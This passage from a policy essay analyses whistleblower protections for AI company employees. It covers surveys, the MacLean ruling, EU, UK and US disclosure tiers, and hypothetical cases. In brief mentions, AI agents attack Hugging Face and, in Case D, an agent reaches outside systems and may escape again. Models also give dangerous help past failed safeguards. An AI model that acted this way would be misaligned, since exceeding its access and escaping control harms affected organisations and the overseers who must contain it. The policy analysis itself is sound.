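These percentages may not describe the whole industry, because AIWI distributed the survey partly through its own network and people who are already worried are more likely to answer questions about whistleblowing. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a campaign page that draws on the survey and on interviews, gives no sample size, but it helps explain why staff know so little about the procedures. One respondent found it uncomfortable to ask about them, and a former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken part in training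 on them. Another respondent expected an official report to bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than outright dismissal, and such consequences are hard to prove in court.

AIWI has since designed a second survey with Coventry University and was still inviting responses in June 2026. The survey is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. To screen out impostors, it includes questions that only insiders could easily answer.

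HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* describes a survey of 2,400 executives and employees at companies in general. Three in ten employees felt unsafe reporting harmful AI behaviour, while 90% of executives believed that employees were comfortable raising such concerns. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* describes an interview study in which AI engineers understood and cared about the ethical risks but expected that raising them would harm their careers.

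All of this suggests that hesitation is a more common problem than recklessness. It doesn't fully answer Achiam, because one careless person with access to dangerous information could do a lot of damage even if most of her colleagues were too cautious.

### An air marshal's judgement in court

The US Supreme Court has considered the case of an employee who revealed official secrets because he thought the public was in danger. In July 2003 the government briefed federal air marshals about a plot to hijack airliners. Within days, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) sent marshals in Las Vegas a text message cancelling their overnight missions. A supervisor told one of them, Robert MacLean, that the agency wanted to save money on hotels. MacLean thought the cut was dangerous, and illegal because federal law required marshals on high-risk flights. When he could not get his superiors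 to reverse it, he told a reporter. Members of Congress protested after the story appeared, and within 24 hours the agency restored the missions.

The TSA later discovered that MacLean was the source and dismissed him in 2006 for revealing sensitive security information. The law protecting federal whistleblowers excludes disclosures "specifically prohibited by law", and the TSA's own regulations prohibited his.

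In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled seven to two for MacLean. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that an agency's regulation was not enough, because Congress had written "law, rule, or regulation" elsewhere in the same statute but only "law" in this exclusion. Another statute required the TSA to make rules about secrecy, but Roberts concluded that it left the agency to decide what to keep secret and did not itself prohibit MacLean's disclosure. The two dissenting justices thought that this second statute did prohibit the disclosure.

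The government had raised much the same objection as Achiam, warning that secrecy would depend on the "idiosyncratic judgment" of each of the TSA's 60,000 employees. Roberts called the government's safety concerns legitimate but said that Congress or the President would have to address them.

The Court decided who could take away MacLean's protection, and held that the agency could not do so by writing its own rules. It did not weigh his judgement against the need for secrecy, unlike the judge in the BofI case, who weighed competing interests. The lower tribunal still had to decide whether he had reasonably believed there was a substantial and specific danger. The agency took him back later in 2015.

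The ruling's reasoning supports the clause in the federal AI bill that stops companies from using agreements to waive an employee's rights, although the ruling itself does not govern private contracts. In both situations, the organisation that wants the secret kept would otherwise decide how much its staff may report. MacLean's decision to go to a journalist is harder to apply to AI, because neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects disclosures to journalists.

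His case also shows how slowly courts review these decisions. The disclosure restored the missions in a day, but the ruling came more than eleven years later. Judges working at that speed cannot help with an urgent danger and can only make it safer for the next employee to speak.

Hindsight can also distort their review. The TSA's quick reversal made MacLean's warning look sensible, but if the company in Case C quietly delayed its release and fixed the model, the evaluator would have no disaster to cite as evidence. The legal test should therefore be what she could reasonably have believed when she spoke.

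### Three authorities that take reports

An authority can act much faster than a court, if it understands the report and has the power to respond.

| Authority | What it can receive | Technical staff | Can it act when no law is broken? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Office** | Suspected breaches of the AI Act, which people can report anonymously | Technology specialists, with advice from an independent scientific panel | To some extent, over the most capable general-purpose models |
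| **New York Attorney General** | Tips about AI, which the office called for in September 2026 | Mostly lawyers and investigators | It can ask questions and publicise a problem, but it sues over breaches of law |
| **California Attorney General** | Catastrophic risks from covered employees, and breaches of law from any employee | Mostly lawyers and investigators | It can receive the warning and pass it on, but SB 53 gives it no power to stop a lawful release |

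The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. It launched its anonymous reporting tool in November 2025, according to Longterm Wiki, nine months before the Whistleblower Directive began to cover breaches of the AI Act. Since August 2026 the Office has been able to demand documents from a model's developer and run its own evaluation. If that evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a large-scale risk, the Office can ask the developer to reduce the risk and fine it for refusing. The Office does not first have to prove that the developer broke another rule.

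The Office is therefore the best equipped of the three for Case C. But its powers mostly concern models already on the European market, and a warning about a pathogen is most useful before the model is released. An evaluator in San Francisco could send the Office a report, but European law would probably not stop her American employer from dismissing her.

New York's labour law protects employees who report dangers that break no law, but the state's Attorney General may be unable to act on those dangers, because the office mainly has power to investigate and sue over fraud and other illegal conduct. The evaluator in Case C could therefore keep her job, but the release might still go ahead.

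California has a similar mismatch for catastrophic risks. Its Attorney General can seek penalties if a report shows that a company misled the public or broke its own safety framework, but has no such remedy for a danger the company described honestly. The rules are simpler for reports of breaches of law. Bullock and Arnold point out that California's general whistleblower statute protects these reports whether employees make them inside the company or to an agency, and forbids employers to adopt policies that prevent them.

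Both state offices are better suited to Cases A and B. Their lawyers regularly handle discrimination and consumer protection, and can compare a company's records with what it told customers. The offices could investigate Case D as a possible computer crime, but would need outside specialists to judge whether the agent was likely to escape again.

Authorities have interests of their own. Voters elect both attorneys general, who gain more from a case the public understands than from an obscure dispute over test results. The AI Office has to enforce the Act without driving developers out of the European market. The Council on Foreign Relations also found pessimism about government capacity when it surveyed 350 foreign policy experts. Only 5% expected domestic regulators and courts to keep up with AI development by 2035.

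### Advice without confidential information

An employee who doubts her own judgement could ask an expert, but describing the problem might itself breach her agreement. AIWI, then called OAISIS, created a service for this in late 2024. Its launch post, *Launching Third Opinion*, explains how it works:

1. The employee submits a question through Tor, a network that hides who is connecting. She leaves out confidential information and anything that identifies her or her employer.
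2. The service and the employee choose suitable experts together.
3. The experts promise confidentiality before they see the question, and their answers reach the employee through the service, so they never learn who she is.
4. If time allows, the experts can take part in a Delphi round, in which they answer separately, read one another's answers and then revise their own.
5. The service deletes the conversation 21 days after the case ends, or sooner if she asks.

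The post suggests, for example, that an OpenAI employee could have asked which non-disparagement terms are standard in Silicon Valley and which are unacceptable or illegal. An outside lawyer could answer that without seeing the company's documents.

The service is free and leaves the employee to decide what to do with the answer. It says it is not a whistleblowing channel. It also warns that a court could force it to hand over a conversation it had not yet deleted, which is one reason it tells people not to submit secrets.

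The method works best for general questions. The evaluator in Case C could ask how much correct advice on one stage of growing a pathogen would help a novice. But she and her colleagues disagree about a particular model, and the answer may depend on details she can't share, namely which stages the model explained and how easily its safeguards failed. An expert could tell her that 10% is a plausible estimate for that kind of model, but not whether it is right for hers.

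The advice could still help her if her employer later claimed that her belief was unreasonable, because she could show that she had checked it with an independent specialist before reporting it. However, no law gives such advice special weight.

### A proposal for an AI whistleblower office

A public body could offer advice with more authority. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, propose a central office to receive and investigate tips from the whole AI industry. To learn what makes people come forward, they randomly selected 30 cases from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and at the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower support group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. Beri and Baker typically spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, using interviews, news reports and academic work to fill in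 58 items of information.

Some of their findings are ranges, because the sources did not answer every question about every case:

| | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| **Acted at least partly for moral reasons** | At least 87% |
| **Also appeared to hold a grudge** | At least 33% |
| **Took part in the wrongdoing themselves** | 20–33% |
| **Made their first report inside the organisation** | 50% |
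| **Made their last report to an outsider** | At least 83% |
| **Suffered retaliation** | 57–67% |
| **Suffered damage to their careers** | 43–57% |

At least 90% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample of 30 understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. The sample cannot show that employees are good judges, because lists of notable whistleblowers mostly leave out people whose accusations proved wrong and people who decided to stay silent. Beri and Baker acknowledge that they studied only successful cases, that famous ones are over-represented, and that the sample is small.

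The figures on motive are more useful because they support Bouville's view that the law should not test motives. Those who reported often had both a grudge and a moral concern. A rule protecting only people with pure intentions would have excluded at least a third of a group whose reports proved worthwhile.

Beri and Baker recommend anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation, and rewards similar to those of the SEC, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their tips. They also want the office to have enough staff. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and made awards to 47 people. Critics say that only 30 to 50 employees review the tips.

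Rewards could attract false reports as well as true ones. Beri and Baker answer that false reports weaken compliance only if they succeed, so a competent office can tolerate many of them. This is right about the effect on companies, but every false report still leaves staff less time to read true ones.

A reward based on penalties also depends on a breach of law. If the company in Case C released its model lawfully, it would pay no penalty and the evaluator would receive nothing. The proposed office would mainly enforce AI regulations, so it could help her only if it also accepted reports of dangers that break no law.

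Their most relevant recommendation is an advice body that would help potential whistleblowers decide whether they have reasonable cause. Its advice would make an open standard more predictable for an employee before she risks her job. Legislators could go further and make a favourable opinion binding in a later retaliation case, provided she had described the facts honestly. An unfavourable opinion should not count against her, since the body could be wrong and she might later find better evidence.

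### Disagreements about severity

Even with such a body, each evaluator in Case C could have reasonable cause for a different estimate, so neither the body nor a judge would have to decide which estimate was right. Under American law, nobody else has a general duty to decide that before release, so the company decides by going ahead with the release or waiting.

Outside evaluators are in an even weaker position. Koch says it is unclear whether people at independent testing organisations are allowed to use the AI companies' internal whistleblowing systems. Those organisations also depend on the companies for future access to models, which gives them a reason to soften a disagreement.

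Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, describes testing GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release. He thought the testing project was too small and of poor quality, and that the early safety measures did not work. With no support service to turn to, he consulted friends in the AI safety community and then took his concerns to OpenAI's board. The company dismissed him from the project. This is his own account, and in it nobody independent examined whether he or OpenAI was right about the testing.

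A small technical panel could fill this gap if it had access to the model and a duty of secrecy. Company staff and outside testers could both refer a disagreement to it, and the company would have to give it the full results. In Case C, the panel might find that the two groups had made different assumptions about how many people would try to misuse the model, or it might ask for another test. Even without the power to block a release, the panel could help by issuing a written opinion that the higher estimate was credible. Managers would then find it harder to dismiss the evaluator's concern as a personal view, and an authority with few technical staff would have something to act on.

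## Matching the recipient to the harm: tiered disclosure rules

Tiered rules replace the single harm threshold with several, so that an employee needs a stronger justification as the audience grows wider and the information more sensitive. The audience matters because telling a technical panel with a duty of secrecy about a danger that is still uncertain does little harm to the company, while test results printed in a newspaper cannot be made secret again.

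### The four principles of the Right to Warn letter

The 2024 open letter, published on the website Right to Warn on 4 June, asked AI companies to adopt a tiered system voluntarily. Seven signatories gave their names. The other six stayed anonymous, and four of those still worked at OpenAI. The risks they listed run from the entrenchment of existing inequalities, through manipulation and misinformation, to a loss of control that could end in human extinction. They did not say how large a risk had to be before an employee could speak about it. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

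1. The company will not ban criticism over risk-related concerns, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will provide a "verifiably anonymous" way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
3. It will let current and former staff raise such concerns with the public too, so long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
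4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about a risk after other processes have failed.

The signatories qualified the last principle by accepting that employees should try an adequate anonymous process first, once one exists. Until then, they think employees should stay free to go to the public.

William Saunders, one of the signatories, defines the terms in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. A risk-related concern is an argument that a system is causing harm or could cause it in the future. Confidential information is anything non-public about the company. Trade secrets are confidential information that would help another organisation copy the company's systems and so weaken its competitive advantage. The table shows who may receive what under his reading of the four principles.

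| Information | Board, regulators and independent experts | The public, at any time | The public, if the process fails or none exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public facts and personal opinions** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Confidential information about a risk, such as internal discussions** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Trade secrets that bear on a risk** | Yes | No | Yes, but as little as possible |
| **Confidential information unrelated to a risk** | No | No | No |

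The second row is hard to reconcile with the signatories' promise to try the anonymous process first. The two are consistent if that promise covers only trade secrets, but the letter does not state that limit. A company that adopted the principles would have to decide whether the limit applies, because most of what an employee knows about a danger belongs in the second row.

### Where the threshold reappears

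Under these principles, someone has to decide whether a concern is risk-related and whether a process has failed, but not whether a danger is as bad as 50 deaths.

Saunders's definition of a risk-related concern excludes very little. It requires only an argument, without evidence, that a harm "could" happen, however unlikely. He says it would exclude an employee who used a company's monthly invitation to post about safety work to complain about her manager, because the complaint has nothing to do with the systems she builds. But a complaint that the manager cut a safety test from three weeks to three days would concern both the manager and a risk. Ryan Beiermeister's objection to erotica in ChatGPT would also qualify, so on a literal reading she could have published the internal debate about the launch straight away.

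A reporting process has clearly failed when the company ignores a report. In another of Saunders's examples, company policy allows 30 days for a reply, the company doesn't reply, and the employee then talks to a reporter, sharing as few confidential details as possible. If the company instead replied on day 29 that it had considered her concern and would release the model anyway, it would say that the process had worked. Saunders thinks companies should avoid retaliating against people who publicly claim that a process has failed, which leaves much of that judgment to the employee.

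His plan does include outside bodies that could settle the disagreement. They would receive reports at the same time as the board, so an organisation with no stake in the launch would see both the concern and the company's answer. He suggests that this organisation could then announce, without giving details, that it had received several confidential concerns and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly on a particular issue. This would warn the public without the employee having to publish anything.

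So the principles mostly move the threshold rather than remove it. That can still be an improvement, because a wrong decision does less harm when few people receive the information. In the earlier example of a $10 billion disaster, a confidential report was worth investigating if it had more than about a 0.1% chance of being right. Suppose that publishing the evidence would also cost the company $500 million in lost trade secrets, whether or not the warning was right. Even if publication were certain to prevent the disaster, it would be worthwhile on average only if the warning had more than about a 5% chance of being right. With these invented figures, both groups of evaluators in Case C could justify a confidential report, but only those who put the risk at 10% could justify publication. Their disagreement would matter only if the confidential report didn't lead to action.

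### Europe's conditions for going public

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), lets employees report breaches directly to an authority. Member states must encourage them to report inside the organisation first, but only where it can deal with the breach effectively and the employee sees no risk of retaliation. The Council of the European Union (2019) defended this encouragement by arguing that internal reports help to resolve risks early.

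Publication is harder to justify. Article 15, headed *Public Disclosures*, protects an employee who goes public if she meets any one of these conditions:

- She reported to an authority, with or without telling her employer first, and nobody took appropriate action by the deadline.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
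- She has reasonable grounds to believe that going to an authority would bring retaliation or achieve little because of the particular circumstances, for instance because the authority is colluding with the company.

Only the danger condition sets a threshold for harm, and that threshold is not numerical. Its reference to irreversible damage puts into law the idea behind Parfit's comparison of the two wars. The other two conditions could in principle cover a modest harm, but the Directive lets member states allow an authority to close a "clearly minor" case. An employee whose report was closed for that reason would struggle to show that nobody had taken appropriate action.

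The federal AI bill's test of an "appropriate" response applies even to reports to a regulator. The same vague word is less of a problem in Article 15 because it restricts only publication. An employee who is unsure whether the response was appropriate can still go back to the authority.

Article 15 may not protect an engineer worried about a lawful danger, because the Directive covers only breaches of EU law. If she does qualify, Article 21 also protects her from liability for breaking a confidentiality agreement, provided she reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. The appendix to OpenAI's reporting policy for European staff follows this system.

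### The British tiers

The United Kingdom has more tiers and covers a wider range of subjects. The *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998* added its tiers to the *Employment Rights Act 1996* as sections 43C to 43H. A worker must reasonably believe that her disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of failure. These include crimes, breaches of legal duties, and dangers to health or safety. A danger to one person is enough, even if the employer has broken no law.

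| Section | Recipient | What the worker needs in addition |
|---|---|---|
| **43C** | Her employer | Nothing |
| **43D** | A lawyer, for legal advice | Nothing |
| **43E** | A government minister, for staff of certain public bodies | Nothing |
| **43F** | A regulator on an official list | A reasonable belief that the matter is within its remit and the information is substantially true |
| **43G** | Anyone else, including the press | A reasonable belief that the information is substantially true, no motive of personal gain, an accepted reason for going outside, and a disclosure that is reasonable in all the circumstances |
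| **43H** | Anyone else, if the failure is "exceptionally serious" | The same as 43G, but without the accepted reason for going outside |

Section 43G accepts any of three reasons: the worker has already told her employer or the regulator, she reasonably expects punishment if she does, or no regulator covers the subject and she reasonably expects her employer to hide the evidence. Several tiers also required good faith until Parliament removed that condition in 2013, so a grudge no longer defeats a claim. The ban on personal gain remains. Section 43J voids any contract term that would take these rights away.

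Section 43H is the nearest British equivalent to a catastrophe rule. It lets a worker go straight to the press, and it doesn't list qualifying pathways to harm or set a minimum number of victims. But the failure she discloses must be "exceptionally serious", which the Act does not define. Her belief about the facts need only be reasonable, but the failure must actually be that serious. She could describe the facts correctly and still lose her protection because a tribunal considered them less serious than she did. Europe's Article 15 is easier to satisfy because it requires only reasonable grounds to believe that a breach may be a danger.

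### Two British cases about going to the press

Josie Stewart, a Foreign Office civil servant, argued that she had met the test in section 43G or section 43H (Employment Tribunal order, 2023). She had given an anonymous interview to the BBC programme *Newsnight* about Britain's 2021 evacuation from Afghanistan, alleging failings that endangered people in Kabul. A BBC journalist accidentally revealed that she was the source, and in 2022 the Foreign Office withdrew her security clearance and dismissed her. It argued that it had no choice because she could not work without clearance and it had no other suitable role for her, according to the BBC's *Kabul evacuation whistleblower wins unfair dismissal case*.

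Stewart won in 2025. *Blowing the whistle to the media*, by the law firm Linklaters, explains the tribunal's reasoning. A colleague had raised similar concerns internally and then resigned, and Stewart inferred that he had been pressured to leave. He had since made his allegations public, and ministers were denying them. The tribunal thought it reasonable for her to expect a poor reception inside the department and to turn to the country's public service broadcaster. In James and West's *FCDO whistleblower wins case against government*, her solicitors call the ruling the first of its kind for a civil servant.

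This reasoning fits section 43G better than section 43H. Neither law firm reports that the tribunal found the failure exceptionally serious, even though lives were allegedly at stake, so the case gives an AI employee little help in understanding what "exceptionally serious" means. It is also a first-instance decision, which other tribunals do not have to follow.

Edwin Jesudason, a children's surgeon, lost his case after sending allegations about his hospital department to the healthcare regulator, the BBC, Channel 4 and others. The hospital accepted that the law protected his disclosure to the regulator. Old Square Chambers' *Court of Appeal considers causation and the reach of s.43G* (2020) describes his argument that the same letter must therefore be protected whoever received it. The court rejected this because it would "wholly undermine" the safeguards in the Act. It was not reasonable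 to send the complaints to journalists, because most were old or false and the Royal College of Surgeons had investigated and thought the problems unlikely to recur.

The court held that whistleblowers bear some responsibility for how they frame their complaints, and an AI evaluator should expect the same treatment. If her report mixes one well-supported danger with ten stale grievances, she might safely send it to a regulator but lose her job if she copies it to a reporter.

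### The cost of waiting

Moving through the tiers can take much longer than an AI incident lasts. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for three days, but an employee in Dublin could spend more than nine months reporting to her company and then to an authority before the first condition of Article 15 allowed her to publish. Her company may take seven days to acknowledge her report and another three months to answer it. The authority then has three months, or six in justified cases.

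An employee can shorten the wait by going straight to the authority, and Article 15's exception for imminent danger removes the wait altogether. De George's rule of thumb requires an employee to exhaust every internal channel up to the board and has no such exception, so it is a poor guide in an emergency. The Right to Warn proposal avoids much of the problem because the board, the regulator and the independent experts would all hear at once.

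Internal reports also expose the person who makes them. AIWI points to *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers*, the 2018 case in which the US Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act's protection against retaliation does not cover people who report a securities violation to their employer but not to the SEC. An employee who goes to her manager first because company policy encourages it may therefore be unprotected by this statute when she does so. Her report also makes a later leak easier to trace, since the company already knows who raised the subject.

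For these reasons the National Whistleblower Center, an American support group, generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels, especially where reports go to the company's lawyers, who owe their duty to the company. This advice seems too general for AI safety work, where an engineer may find a fault that her manager can fix the same day. It makes more sense when managers already know about the danger and have accepted it. A private lawyer is usually safer to approach first than a manager or regulator, and both section 43D and the American trade secret immunity allow disclosure to one.

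### When publication is itself dangerous

Saunders sorts information by its commercial value. By his definition, instructions for making a pathogen are not a trade secret, because they would not help a competitor copy the model. They would fall in the second row of the table, which lists what an employee may tell the public at any time. Saunders surely does not want employees to publish such instructions, and the signatories accept that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, but the categories themselves do not prevent it. They also do not protect the private messages of the teenagers in Case B.

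The Directive leaves national rules on classified material in place, but excluding that material would not solve this either, because a company's own test results are not normally classified. The British reasonableness test and the necessity condition in Article 21 work better, since an employee can almost always reveal that a model gives dangerous help without publishing the help itself. A tiered rule for AI should make this limit explicit by adding a category for information that someone could use to hurt people. Only secure authorities and experts should receive that information, even after every other process has failed.

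### Should American law protect disclosure to the public?

SB 53 and the federal AI bill protect disclosures only to authorities and people inside the company. In July 2026, AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a think tank, published two papers with conflicting positions on whether American legislators should go further. Karl Koch and Abra Ganz co-wrote both.

In their guide to AI whistleblowing law, Ganz and Koch accept that international best practice protects public disclosure when a danger is urgent or grave, or when wrongdoing goes persistently unaddressed. They advise against it in the United States because it would be unprecedented there. In their proposed amendments to the federal bill, Gitau and colleagues also call it unprecedented, but they recommend it under any one of three conditions:

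- The employee has already reported inside or outside the company, and nobody has taken adequate action within a reasonable period.
- She reasonably believes that there is an imminent and serious danger to public safety or health.
- She reasonably believes that other channels would be futile or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence.

They would exclude classified information. They argue that the bill's silence leaves employees to choose between official channels that have demonstrably failed and publication without protection. They also present public disclosure as an alternative to heavier regulation, arguing that companies could develop freely if staff could alert the public as soon as a risk appeared.

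Neither paper explains the difference. The reason may be that a general guide for legislators is less ambitious than a list of improvements to one bill. The point about precedent is weaker than both papers suggest. Teresa Chambers spoke to the *Washington Post* and Robert MacLean to a television reporter, and both eventually got their jobs back under federal whistleblower law. A general rule of this kind would still be new for private companies, which have trade secrets to lose.

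Imminent danger is the easiest of the three conditions to defend, because the official channels may be too slow to help. The futility condition could make the other two irrelevant. The AI staff in AIWI's survey had little faith in the government, and if that general distrust counted as a reasonable belief in futility, almost anyone could go directly to the press. Article 15 avoids this by requiring that the low prospect of success be due to the particular circumstances of the case, and Congress could copy that wording.

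The first condition is also looser than its European counterpart. Gitau and colleagues would let an employee publish once her company had failed to respond, while Article 15 requires that an authority has had a chance to act. Requiring a report to an authority first, except in an emergency, would delay her somewhat but would address much of Joshua Achiam's complaint about staff disclosing secrets on their own judgement.

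### The four test cases under tiered rules

Saunders describes a situation much like Case A, in which a company openly discusses internally how little it cares whether its systems make fair decisions. He thinks an employee should be able to say so in public. Under his scheme, the employee in Case A could therefore quote her managers' messages to a journalist but give the ranking code only to a regulator. A British or European employee should instead go to an authority first and consider the press only if the authority does nothing. The harm is serious, but she would have trouble claiming an emergency because a regulator can correct it and a court can compensate for much of it.

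British law protects the worker in Case B much more than SB 53 does. The chatbot has endangered the health of particular people, and the law doesn't require a minimum number of victims or a single incident. If managers knew and did nothing, she could tell a regulator at once, and after raising the matter internally she would have a good argument for telling the press. If they were already repairing the chatbot, a tribunal would probably find publication unreasonable. Either way, she should describe the pattern and leave out the transcripts.

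Case C has the gravest possible harm and the strongest reasons for a small audience. The evaluator's full results should go only to people who can keep them secret, and even a 1% estimate justifies sending them. If the release is days away and no authority responds, she may have grounds to tell the public that trained evaluators disagree about a serious biological risk, but never to publish the method. In Europe she would also need a breach, for example of the AI Act's duty to reduce the large-scale risks of the most capable models. With a breach, the small probability would matter less, because Article 15 of the Whistleblower Directive refers to a "risk" of irreversible damage. In Britain she would have to show that people's safety was likely to be endangered, which is easier than showing that they were likely to be harmed.

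In Case D the obvious recipients are the organisations whose systems the agent reached, since they can close the gap and look for damage. Tiered laws protect such warnings poorly. In Britain a warning to the victims would usually fall under section 43G, the same tier as a disclosure to a newspaper, although a tribunal should find it much easier to accept a private warning as reasonable. The Directive protects internal reports, reports to authorities and disclosures that put information in the public domain. Read literally, it does not cover a private email to the hacked company. The employee would be legally safer telling an authority and hoping it passed the message on quickly, or going public, which would reveal the weakness to other attackers. Legislators could fix this by also protecting disclosures to any organisation or person the danger directly threatens, limited to the information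 they need to protect themselves.
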